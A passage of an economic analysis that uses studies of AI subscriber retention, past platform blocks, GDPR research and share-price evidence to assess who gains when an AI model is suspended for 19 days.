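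The table leaves out new customers. A firm with 100 customers that loses half of them each year has to sign up 50 new ones a year to stay the same size, or between two and three every 19 days. Some people who would have joined during the suspension will join later, but others will have chosen a rival by then. A firm with high turnover could lose as much from these missed sign-ups as from the customers who left.

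### How long AI subscribers normally stay

The best data on turnover come from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in October 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research. It uses anonymised credit and debit card records to follow payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The records cover 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, because a card used that often is probably the person's main one. This leaves 82 million consumers, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

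In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four providers; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all the paying consumers were on basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

Most new subscribers left within a year. The table combines figures from Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, and from 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper.

| Provider | Still paying after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
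|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 30% |
| xAI | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 33% |
| Google | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | 20–25% |

The Chinese report gives 25% for Google, but the paper's range for the four providers starts at 20%. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers for a year.

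Other sources suggest that subscribers are more loyal. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. About 80% were still paying six months later, compared with 55% in the card study. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* puts ChatGPT's retention at 74% after nine months. PNC, an American bank, found that the average AI subscription lasts seven months, according to CBS News.

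A large part of the gap between 55% and 80% probably comes from which customers the researchers followed. Egan and colleagues tracked people from their first payment, when many are only trying the product. YipitData tracked everyone who was paying on one day, including people who had subscribed for years and were unlikely to cancel. YipitData also warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make its figure too high.

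This difference affects who gains from a suspension, because many of the customers who leave the restricted firm are established there but new to the rival they join. Suppose eight long-standing ChatGPT subscribers move to another provider. At YipitData's rate, OpenAI would have kept about six of them for the next six months. If they behave like Anthropic's first-time subscribers in the card data, their new provider would keep about three. The other five may return to ChatGPT, try a third service or stop paying for AI.

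People who switch because they lost a product they liked may behave differently from people who are just curious. Their need for a replacement could make them stay longer than ordinary new subscribers, but they also have a product they liked to return to. The card study can't settle this because none of the four providers had a long suspension in the United States during the period it covers.

### Switching when a new model comes out

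Egan and colleagues also found that people switched more around major model releases. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who moved to that company from another provider or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next, according to 凤凰网. If that is a relative increase, a monthly share of 4% would rise to 5% in the month of the release, which is a noticeable but modest gain.

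Customers' tastes help explain why they switch so readily. In the researchers' model of demand, people who like OpenAI's products also tend to like Anthropic's, with a correlation of 0.89. How much they like AI in general matters much more than how much they like a particular company. They also respond strongly to price. A provider that raised its price by 10% would lose an estimated 46% of its paying users.

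A restricted firm that returns with a lower price or a better model may win back many of the customers who left and attract some new ones. A higher price could have the opposite effect. The rival can keep the customers it gained by releasing something better just as the suspension ends.

Paying for two services at once is common, but Egan and colleagues found that this has become less common as each provider's products have come to do more. Customers who subscribe to a rival during a suspension are therefore increasingly likely to keep only one of the two services when access returns. YipitData's figures are consistent with this. Among people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 72.5% still paid for ChatGPT six months later, compared with 80.4% of other ChatGPT subscribers.

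Other researchers doubt that launches take many users from rivals. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that the whole market grew around every major launch it tracked, and that Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model. But a user base can grow even as some users leave for a rival. If Claude loses 5 users to ChatGPT and gains 8 people who are new to AI, its user base grows by 3. Egan and colleagues could detect such losses because they followed individuals. During a suspension, the restricted firm may have no new users to offset its losses.

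### What the card study leaves out

The study excludes free users, who make up the great majority of chatbot users. They have no subscription to cancel and can try a rival for free, so they probably switch more easily than subscribers. The study may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, as Faisal points out. A customer who stops paying by card and subscribes through an app store could look like someone who left. Card records also don't show why customers cancelled or whether they kept using the free version.

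The study also leaves out business accounts. Consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so its results apply more to a suspension at OpenAI than to one at Anthropic. Companies that sell software to businesses kept a median of 91% of their annual revenue from existing customers in 2025, according to a survey Lisa cites. That figure measures revenue, not customers, and AI companies may do worse. But if Anthropic's business customers are anywhere near as loyal, the last column of the worked example fits them better, and any that Anthropic loses for good will cost it much more.

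The data end in April 2026, before Fable 5 was released. Nordqvist notes that one of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the records. Yao says Fiserv did not direct the study.

### Restrictions on other services that ended

Three other services lost access to a national market and later got it back. Only two of them faced full blocks.

| Service and country | What stopped | Dates | Could existing users continue? |
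|---|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil | The whole service | 30 August to 8 October 2024 | Only by getting round the block |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | New downloads of the app | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Yes |
| Grok in Indonesia | The chatbot | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Not through its own site or app |
| Grok in Malaysia | The chatbot | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Not through its own site or app |
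| Grok in the Philippines | The chatbot | About a week in January 2026 | Not through its own site or app |

DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korea's app stores after the country's privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. Before the suspension, the research firm Wiseapp Retail had estimated that about 1.2 million people in South Korea used the app in one week of January, second only to ChatGPT. Those users still had access, so their continued use afterwards would not show that customers return after losing it.

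A stop on downloads can still shrink a service, because existing users leave and no new ones replace them. If DeepSeek's users had left at the same rate as OpenAI's new subscribers in the card study, roughly 70 of every 100 would have remained at the end of its suspension, which lasted a little over ten weeks. The share may have been lower, because DeepSeek's app was free and many people had probably installed it out of curiosity. But most of the users who left would have done so without the suspension too. The loss caused by the suspension is the number of new users DeepSeek would have gained and kept, minus those who used the website or installed the app later.

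Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The blocks were short, and X, which has Grok built into it, stayed open. Grok's users could easily switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, so these cases are closer to today's market than Italy's was in 2023. But Grok returned with tighter limits on editing images of real people. Anyone who had used it mainly for that would have had less reason to come back, so a fall in use after the blocks would not necessarily mean users had found a better chatbot.

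Brazil's suspension of X is the best-documented case of users moving to rivals. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered the suspension after X failed to name a legal representative in the country, and he threatened to fine people who used a VPN to reach X. Bluesky, a much smaller social network, reported about 2.6 million new accounts within days. More than 85% of them, or about 2.2 million, were from Brazil, which is roughly one for every ten of the 20 million or more Brazilians who used X.

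It is harder to tell how many of them Bluesky kept. It had more than 20 million accounts by late November, but many of the later ones belonged to Americans who left X after the US presidential election. The total also still includes anyone who joined in September and went back to X in October, because it counts accounts whether or not people use them. Threads, the rival network owned by Meta, grew from about 200 million monthly users in August to about 275 million at the end of October. That figure would fall if people left, but it covers the whole world, and Threads was growing quickly outside Brazil.

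A better measure would be the share of Brazilians who joined either network in September and were still using it in December, compared with the same share in another country. Even that would be an uncertain guide to how AI customers behave. People use a social network because others are there, so if most of a person's contacts return to X, the person has to return too. A chatbot works just as well if everyone else uses a different one, so customers of a suspended AI firm can more easily stay with a rival or go back on their own.

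### Whether a dispute with the government attracts customers

Ordinary customers kept access to Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, so they could respond to the news by signing up. On 27 February 2026, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, hours before OpenAI made its deal with the department.

Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37% that Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That Saturday, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and its downloads fell 13%.

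The deletions are the best evidence of sympathy for Anthropic, or at least anger at OpenAI, because someone who is just curious about Claude can install it without deleting ChatGPT. However, a 295% rise can start from a small number. If 1 in 1,000 users normally deletes the app each day, about 4 in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so some of these people may have kept paying OpenAI.

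The downloads are more ambiguous, because people may have installed Claude out of sympathy with Anthropic or out of curiosity. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and several days of headlines would have introduced it to many people who had no opinion about military contracts. Reaching the top of the app store then gave it more publicity. Figures on how many new users stopped using ChatGPT would help separate the two motives, since sympathisers had a reason to leave OpenAI while curious people could use both.

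Claude was also growing before the dispute. The New Consumer (2026) reports that consumer spending on it began rising sharply around the end of 2025, about two months before the dispute. Anthropic released its Claude 4.6 models in February and advertised during that month's Super Bowl. Faisal reports that the share of consumers paying Anthropic tripled between January and April, and connects the increase to Claude 4.6. The dispute fell in the same period, so comparing January with April can't separate its effect from that of the new models.

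Another set of card data shows slower growth. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites Indagari, a firm that analyses the spending of about 28 million Americans. Indagari found that Claude's paying customers increased by about 75% between January and June. That is about 12% a month, whereas tripling in three months is about 44% a month. The two samples evidently differ, but Indagari's figures rose steadily, with no sign that the dispute caused a large and lasting jump in March.

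ChatGPT's paying customers show little sign of a lasting boycott either. Over the six months YipitData covered, which included the dispute, 80.4% of the people who had paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December were still paying for ChatGPT at the end of June. Anyone who first subscribed to Claude because of the dispute would have been in this group. A small effect can't be ruled out without the same figure for an earlier six months, but a large one is unlikely.

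ChatGPT's market share among users in general had fallen below half by June, though it still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). But consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, and Google had gained no comparable sympathy from a public fight with the Pentagon, so ChatGPT would probably have lost share even without the dispute.

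The dispute very likely gave Claude a burst of new users, some of them drawn by sympathy, but most of its growth in paying customers that spring probably had other causes. A suspended firm can benefit from such a burst only if it still has something to sell to sympathisers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 and OpenAI did not in Italy.

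## How the GDPR changed entry, exit and concentration

The European Union passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It binds every firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. A firm needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, to use personal data. It must limit the data it collects and let people see, correct, delete or transfer what it holds about them. National authorities can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Because the GDPR is permanent and applies to all competitors, research on it helps explain which firms survive a regulation and which never start. It is much less useful for predicting where customers go when one product disappears for a few weeks, since the suspended firm can try to win them back afterward.

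### How compliance costs favour large firms

A firm enters a market if it expects to earn more than it spends. Much of the work the GDPR requires is a fixed cost, meaning that it doesn't depend on how many customers the firm has. A firm has to get legal advice, write a privacy policy and build a way for users to delete their data before it has its first customer. Suppose this costs €50,000 a year.

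| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Largest possible fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 50% | 20,000% |
| €1 million | 5% | 2,000% |
| €10 million | 0.5% | 200% |
| €1 billion | 0.005% | 4% |

The smallest firm in the table would probably close, or never open, while the firm earning €10 million would hardly notice the cost. A company with €1 billion in revenue has more data to audit and would pay more than €50,000, but probably not ten thousand times what the smallest firm would.

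The maximum fine is also a larger share of revenue for small firms, because the limit is €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. European authorities had issued 1,054 fines by April 2022, totalling more than €1.6 billion, an average of about €1.5 million, according to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022).

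In October 2019 the same researchers surveyed 650 German mobile app developers. Administrative burdens troubled 85% of them, and extra costs troubled 48%. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

Janßen and colleagues describe the developer's decision with a simple model. The developer's forecast of an app's revenue is r = ρ + ε, where ρ is what the app will really earn and ε is the forecasting error. Before the GDPR, the developer launches the app if r is greater than the development cost, C₀. The GDPR raises that cost to C₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, because the app can no longer use personal data so freely to target advertisements. The developer then launches the app only if

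r − Δ > C₁.

For example, an app that costs €20,000 to build and is expected to earn €30,000 is worth launching. If the GDPR raises the cost to €25,000 and cuts expected revenue to €22,000, the developer would expect to lose €3,000 and so doesn't build it.

If the same app is already on sale, the developer has spent the €20,000. The developer can now either spend €5,000 on compliance and earn €22,000, or withdraw the app and earn nothing, so the app stays. Developers therefore withdraw existing apps only if the apps earn very little, and they have no reason to do so before the law takes effect. Launches can fall earlier because developers know the law is coming.

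### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps rose from 2.1 million to 2.8 million by the end of 2017, then fell by almost a third during 2018. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. After that, new app launches were 47% lower than before, with a plausible range of roughly 30% to 60%.

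The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so most people lost little. The apps that were never launched matter more, because some of them would have become popular and nobody can know which.

About 50 of every 1,000 new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year. If launches fall by 47%, 528 apps appear instead of 1,000. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would abandon only the failures, and all 50 popular apps would still appear. If they couldn't predict it at all, the number of popular apps would fall in proportion, to about 26. Janßen and colleagues found that the number fell by 40%, which would leave 30, so developers can apparently predict which apps will fail only slightly better than chance.

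The researchers then estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They built a model of demand in which apps can partly replace one another, then removed 47% of the apps in the mid-2017 store at random. In the model, consumer surplus fell by 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. This is a forecast for a distant future in which every app in the store dates from the years of low entry, not a measure of what users had already lost by 2019.

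The paper's headline loss of about a third is also near the top of its own range. That figure comes from removing apps at random, which assumes that developers have no foresight about quality. When the researchers gave developers just enough foresight to match the observed fall in popular apps, the loss shrank to 17.5%, even though the correlation between predicted and actual quality was only 0.12. If apps are much closer substitutes than the researchers estimated, the loss is about 13%.

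### Whether the GDPR caused the fall

Google was also cleaning up its store in these years, and some of the missing apps may be ones it removed. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) made this objection in a response to the paper, pointing out that 116,654 apps vanished on 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Another half a million were gone by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady until 19 May and fell by another 750,000 by October.

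Almost half of the fall came before the law applied. This fits poorly with Janßen and colleagues' model, which predicts that existing apps leave when the law takes effect and not earlier. Their quarterly data can't distinguish an app that left in April from one that left in June. The one-day drop also looks more like a store operator removing apps than thousands of developers withdrawing theirs on the same day.

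The Oxford researchers suggest three actions by Google that might explain why the apps disappeared. Google had improved its software for detecting copies of other apps. In early 2017 it had warned that it might hide or remove apps that asked for sensitive data without a privacy policy, and the researchers think it acted on this warning only in 2018. It had also announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, but this explanation is weak because a forum post the researchers cite dates the requirement to late 2018, after most of the apps had gone.

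Janßen and colleagues knew about some of Google's policies but thought these came too early or too late to explain the exits. They blame the GDPR partly because 29.7% of the apps that requested sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others, and because the apps that left had received fewer updates. But both patterns would also appear if Google had been removing neglected apps and apps that broke its privacy rules.

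In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A difference-in-differences study using these countries as the unaffected group might find almost no effect. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, which leaves no unaffected group. But a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same figures, so comparing countries doesn't establish the cause either.

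Apps that disappeared from the German Play Store also disappeared from Play Stores outside the EU. Europe supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue in 2018, according to the Oxford researchers, so a developer with valuable customers elsewhere could have withdrawn from Europe alone. Some hobbyists may have found it simpler to delete an unprofitable app everywhere, but that is unlikely to explain most of a million disappearances.

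Apple's store offers a partial check, since Google's clean-up couldn't affect it. The number of apps there barely changed when the GDPR took effect, and fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the following quarter. But new launches, which were roughly 200,000 a quarter on each store in mid-2017, fell by about half on both. The evidence that the GDPR reduced entry is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it drove out a third of existing apps. However, launches started to fall almost a year before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating it, or the market for apps may have been getting crowded.

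It is also unclear whether entry stayed low. Janßen and colleagues cite a count of about 60,000 new Android apps a quarter in 2020. Another data firm, 42matters, counted 114,800 new listings a month on Google's store that year, or about 344,000 a quarter, according to the trade site PPC Land. The two firms must be counting different things. If the higher figure is comparable with the earlier data, entry on Google's store had more than recovered within two years, and the forecast of a large permanent loss would be wrong. For Apple's store, 42matters counted 39,300 a month, or about 118,000 a quarter, which is consistent with a lasting fall.

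The study has not appeared in a journal. Waldfogel (2026), one of its four authors, still listed it as a working paper in a January 2026 CV.

### Websites dropped small suppliers and kept Google

Most websites depend on other companies to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos. These suppliers often receive data about a site's visitors, so each one became a legal risk under the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined which suppliers websites dropped. They scanned 27,303 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, starting two days before the deadline. They connected through a server in France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors.

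The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Three-quarters of the fall came within a couple of days of the deadline. Concentration rose 17% at the same time, from 146 to 171 on the usual index, where a monopoly scores 10,000. These values are low mainly because the calculation treats hundreds of suppliers of different services as one market. Among suppliers that measure a site's audience, the index was already above 4,000.

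| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site after a week | Suppliers per site by December | Concentration after a week | Concentration by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
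| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | +123.6% | +4.9% | +56.5% |

Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In the same situation, sites kept Google's audience-measurement service 93.5% of the time and, in social media, kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6%.

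A firm can gain market share while losing customers if its competitors lose proportionally more. Suppose Google supplies 80 websites and a small competitor supplies 20. After a new privacy law, two sites drop Google and six drop the competitor. Google's share rises from 80% to about 85%, because it now has 78 of the remaining 92 contracts. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern after the GDPR. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained share in advertising and audience measurement.

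Fixed costs alone can't explain this result, because websites chose which suppliers to keep and the suppliers didn't leave the market. A site that wants to reduce its legal risk may keep the supplier with the best product or the one it trusts most to follow the law, and either reason could favour Google. Johnson and colleagues found little evidence that concentration rose because visitors are more willing to share data with companies they recognise. It rose by 20% on sites with a tool for requesting consent or giving notice of cookies, and by 17% on sites without one.

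By the end of 2018, the average site was using as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and overall concentration was back to its earlier level. Only advertising, the part of the industry regulators had criticised most, still had noticeably fewer suppliers per site and higher concentration.

Weak enforcement probably helped websites return to their old habits. Regulators issued no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites illegally loaded suppliers' software before asking for consent. But the number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 suppliers in December 2018 instead of 14.6, so the law may still have been reducing the number slightly. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week estimates much more than their December ones, because they scanned the sites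 only once before the deadline and found no group of sites clearly unaffected by the GDPR. The journal version of their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same main figures and the same fading of the effects.

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for longer, from 12 months before the GDPR to six months after it, which gave them a much better view of earlier trends. They observed the sites as an American visitor would, and still found that sites had cut back on suppliers, including sites that the GDPR didn't legally bind. Both teams found a relative gain for Google despite observing from different continents, which makes the result more convincing. However, Peukert and colleagues found larger changes on less popular websites, while Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts on sites with larger audiences. Johnson's sample contained only leading sites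 in each country, which may explain the difference.

A later study of mobile apps also found that small suppliers did worse than large ones, but the effects were much smaller. App developers often use ready-made code from other companies, for example to show advertisements, and this code can collect users' data. Jin, Liu and Wagman (2024), in *The GDPR and SDK Usage In Android Mobile Apps*, compared apps offered only in five EU countries with apps offered only in the United States. After giving more weight to apps with more users, they found no significant difference in the average user's exposure to this code. Among apps offered in both places, exposure to code from minor providers fell by 4.2%, and nothing else changed significantly.

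### Fewer venture deals in Europe

Start-ups often spend investors' money for years before they make a profit, so a rule that makes them less profitable can stop them from getting started. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, investment in EU start-ups did worse relative to investment in US start-ups, but estimates of the gap vary by version of the study and by measure.

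*Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the think tank ITIF, reports 18% fewer deals and a fall of more than 50% in the money invested, based on the first few months. A press release from DCI, a research group on data policy, reports 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. Together those figures imply total investment was about 51% lower, since 0.739 × 0.662 = 0.49. The advertising trade site AdExchanger, reporting on the published article, puts the fall in investment at 36%.

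All of these figures measure the change relative to what happened elsewhere, although ITIF presents its figure as a plain fall. A relative fall can be very different from a plain one. If deals in the United States rise from 100 to 120 while deals in the EU fall from 100 to 90, the EU has 25% fewer than if its deals had grown at the American rate, but only 10% fewer than before.

The comparison could also exaggerate the loss, because money that moves from a European start-up to an American one counts twice, like a user who leaves one AI firm for another. But American start-ups with European customers also have to follow the GDPR, and any harm to them would make the comparison understate the loss. It isn't clear which problem is larger.

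The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, reports the greatest losses for newer start-ups, for those that relied on data and for those that sold to consumers. This pattern is more persuasive evidence of the GDPR's effect than the size of the losses, because a general slump in European investment would probably have hurt other start-ups just as much. The theory also predicts the most harm to new firms, which have the least revenue from which to pay a fixed cost.

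The timing is more puzzling, because the study found a much weaker effect between April 2016, when the EU passed the law, and May 2018, when it took effect. An investor who funded a company in 2017 should have known that it would have to comply within a year. Many investors may not have been paying attention. Janßen and colleagues report that Google searches for "GDPR" rose only a little after 2016 and then jumped in the quarter when the law took effect. If so, some of the drop in 2018 could reflect alarm that might have faded once investors understood the rules, but the published study covers too short a period to tell.

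### What users gained in privacy

The GDPR was meant to protect people's data, so a fall in the number of apps or deals isn't automatically a loss to society. In Janßen and colleagues' data, the usage-weighted share of new apps that requested at least one kind of sensitive data fell from 57% to 47%. For all apps in use, it fell from 75% to 71%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because apps had been getting less intrusive for years. Allowing for that trend reduced the GDPR's estimated effect on new apps from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

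They also tried to estimate what the improvement was worth, using earlier studies that had valued each sensitive request an app doesn't make at $0.25 to $2.50 a year. For a person with 45 apps, the change they observed would be worth $1.13 to $11.25 a year, compared with an estimated loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps to choose from.

This comparison doesn't show that the costs of the GDPR exceed its benefits. The $28.74 comes from the forecast in which developers have no foresight, and it falls to about $16 if they have a little. The researchers also have little confidence in their dollar figures, because they lacked a good way to measure how prices affect demand. And they counted only one kind of benefit, though users also gained the right to see and delete their data, and developers had to protect it better.

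Losing some of the missing apps may have done no harm. The Oxford researchers describe apps that copy a paid product, add software to track the user and take sales from the original developer. When launching a product is cheap, a market can end up with more products than is worthwhile, because each new one mostly takes users from the others. Janßen and colleagues calculate that the Play Store had too many apps before the GDPR if the benefit to consumers was less than 28% of their estimate.

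Greater concentration could also undo some of the privacy gain. Jin and colleagues note that an independent assessment had rated code from Google and other major providers as riskier than code from minor ones. If developers respond to a privacy law by dropping small suppliers, users' data may end up with fewer companies without being any safer.

### What could carry over to a short restriction on one AI model

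Businesses that use AI could respond to a restriction as quickly as websites responded to the GDPR. A business worried about legal trouble can drop a supplier within days if it already has another one running, as many businesses that use AI do. But caution may not help the market leader the way it did under the GDPR, when websites apparently saw the largest supplier as a safe choice. In June 2026 the government restricted the leading model itself, which gave cautious customers a reason to switch away from it.

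The effect of fixed costs would apply here only if the restriction left lasting obligations. A suspension that ends without conditions does not change an entrant's costs. A requirement to check every customer's nationality would burden small developers most if it applied to all developers. If it applied only to the restricted firm, all of its competitors, including the small ones, would gain a cost advantage.

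The size of the fall in app launches can't be used to predict how AI developers will respond. A single person can build an app, and tens of thousands of new ones appeared every month before the GDPR. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they plan each model over a much longer period than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. The mass exit of apps is an even poorer guide because, even if the GDPR caused it, the developers who left were avoiding a permanent cost on products that hardly anyone used. The order against Fable 5 imposed no such cost on other firms' models.

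Short restrictions could still discourage new firms if founders expect them to be frequent. Imagine an AI start-up that would earn €12 million a year and spend €11.5 million, leaving a profit of €500,000. If a 19-day suspension stops its revenue but not its spending, it loses about €625,000. A founder who expected one suspension every year would expect a loss and would probably not start the company. One suspension every five years would cost an average of €125,000 a year, and the company would still be worth starting. If frequent suspensions did deter some firms, those could include a few that would have been very successful, as with the missing apps.

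The drop in European venture deals also depended on investors expecting the GDPR to last, so the short-run estimates don't predict how much investment a single suspension would drive away.

The return of the websites' suppliers also doesn't show that customers come back after a suspension. The GDPR was still in force in December 2018, and Google had been available throughout. Websites added suppliers again because the services were useful and regulators had punished almost nobody for using them. A customer deciding whether to return to a restored AI model faces a different choice, between that model and a replacement that has been working in the meantime.

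## How investors respond to a restriction

Investors react to a restriction within hours or days, usually before many customers have decided whether to switch. Share prices therefore offer the earliest evidence of who might gain, including evidence about some firms that don't publish user numbers. But they reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

### What a share price can show

A company is worth the profits that investors expect it to earn in future, with a reduction for delay and risk. If profit grows steadily, the value is

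annual profit ÷ (required return − growth rate).

The required return is the yearly return investors demand for holding the shares, and it is higher for riskier companies. For example, a company that earns $5 billion a year, grows 3% a year and has a required return of 8% is worth $5 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $100 billion.

If a government stops all of that company's business for 19 days, the company loses about $0.26 billion of profit, or 0.3% of its value. But if the episode also makes investors see the company as riskier and demand a return of 8.5% instead of 8%, its value falls to $91 billion, a drop of 9%, even if no customer leaves. A large fall after a short restriction is therefore more likely to come from worry about the future than from lost sales.

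Prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. If investors saw a 40% chance of an order that would cost the company $5 billion, its value was already $2 billion lower, and the announcement lowers it by only another $3 billion. Any other news that day also moves the price.

A rise in a rival's share price doesn't show that customers have switched to the rival. The rise also doesn't give the rival any money, because investors are trading existing shares among themselves. The rival benefits financially only if it sells new shares at the higher price.

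### Italian companies that used AI

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied Italian share prices during the 2023 block on ChatGPT. Nearly all the companies in their sample were users or potential users of AI, not competitors of OpenAI. The results are therefore relevant to customers' losses from a restriction, but can't show which developer gained.

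To identify the companies with most to lose, the researchers used an existing measure of exposure to ChatGPT. Other economists had created it by asking ChatGPT whether it could do or improve the tasks in each occupation, then combining the answers by industry. Information and professional, scientific and technical services counted as the two highly exposed industries. Finance also scored highly, but the researchers left it out because European banks were in turmoil that spring. Because the measure is based on what ChatGPT could do for an industry rather than on actual use, some of the "exposed" companies may hardly have used it.

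Exposed Italian companies did 1.5% worse than other Italian companies in the first three days and 5.5% worse over the whole block. To check whether this happened across Europe, the researchers paired 228 Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the EU and the UK, matched by industry, size and profitability. Outside Italy, exposed companies did 4.7% better than the others. In Italy, after the same adjustments, they did about 4% worse. The study's main result is the difference between those two gaps, a loss of 8.7%. More than half of it comes from exposed companies doing better than others elsewhere in Europe.

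Italian companies younger than the median for their industry also lost 6.8% relative to older ones, and those with a below-median market value lost 7.1% relative to larger ones, again compared with the same gaps abroad. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), Bertomeu says that generative AI helps small businesses reduce larger ones' information advantages. If so, the block protected established companies from their smaller competitors. This resembles the view that large firms gain from restrictions, but it applies to the companies that buy AI.

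### Whether a one-month block could cost 8.7%

A company worth 20 times its annual profit, like the one in the example above, loses only 0.4% of its value if it earns nothing for a month. An 8.7% fall in value equals about 21 months of profit. The actual disruption was much smaller than a month without profit. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers' activity fell by 6.4%. Even if the company's profit fell by 32% for a month, five times as much, its value would drop by little more than 0.1%.

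Many Italians also got around the block. Bertomeu and colleagues reply that staff at listed companies often couldn't. But even a full month without ChatGPT can't explain the figure.

The researchers suggest that the block damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of Italy's AI-exposed companies because investors feared more regulation. They point out that share prices didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. That is consistent with a lasting fear of regulators, but also with a fall unrelated to ChatGPT.

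The timing raises further doubt. Most of the loss came after the first three days, though surprising news normally moves prices quickly. On 12 April the authority published its terms for lifting the order, which should have reassured investors, yet the exposed companies ended the month further behind. The researchers think some investors were slow to react, but unrelated company news during April could also explain the later losses.

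A few large companies may also have driven the result, because the calculation weights companies by market value. The information industry includes telecoms operators, whose shares can fall for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. The researchers got similar results with only British companies as the comparison, and they found that exposed companies did not underperform when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022. These checks are useful, but neither would detect trouble at one or two large Italian companies in April 2023.

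The 8.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of the harm from losing ChatGPT. At most, it measures how much investors feared Italian regulation. The Italian market as a whole didn't react significantly when the block began or when it ended.

The study's evidence on financial analysts is better because it compares people who covered the same company. Analysts based in Italy became 10.9% less likely than foreign analysts to issue any forecast for a given Italian company during the block. The bid-ask spread, the gap between what buyers offer for a share and what sellers ask, also widened for Italian shares, but less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT.

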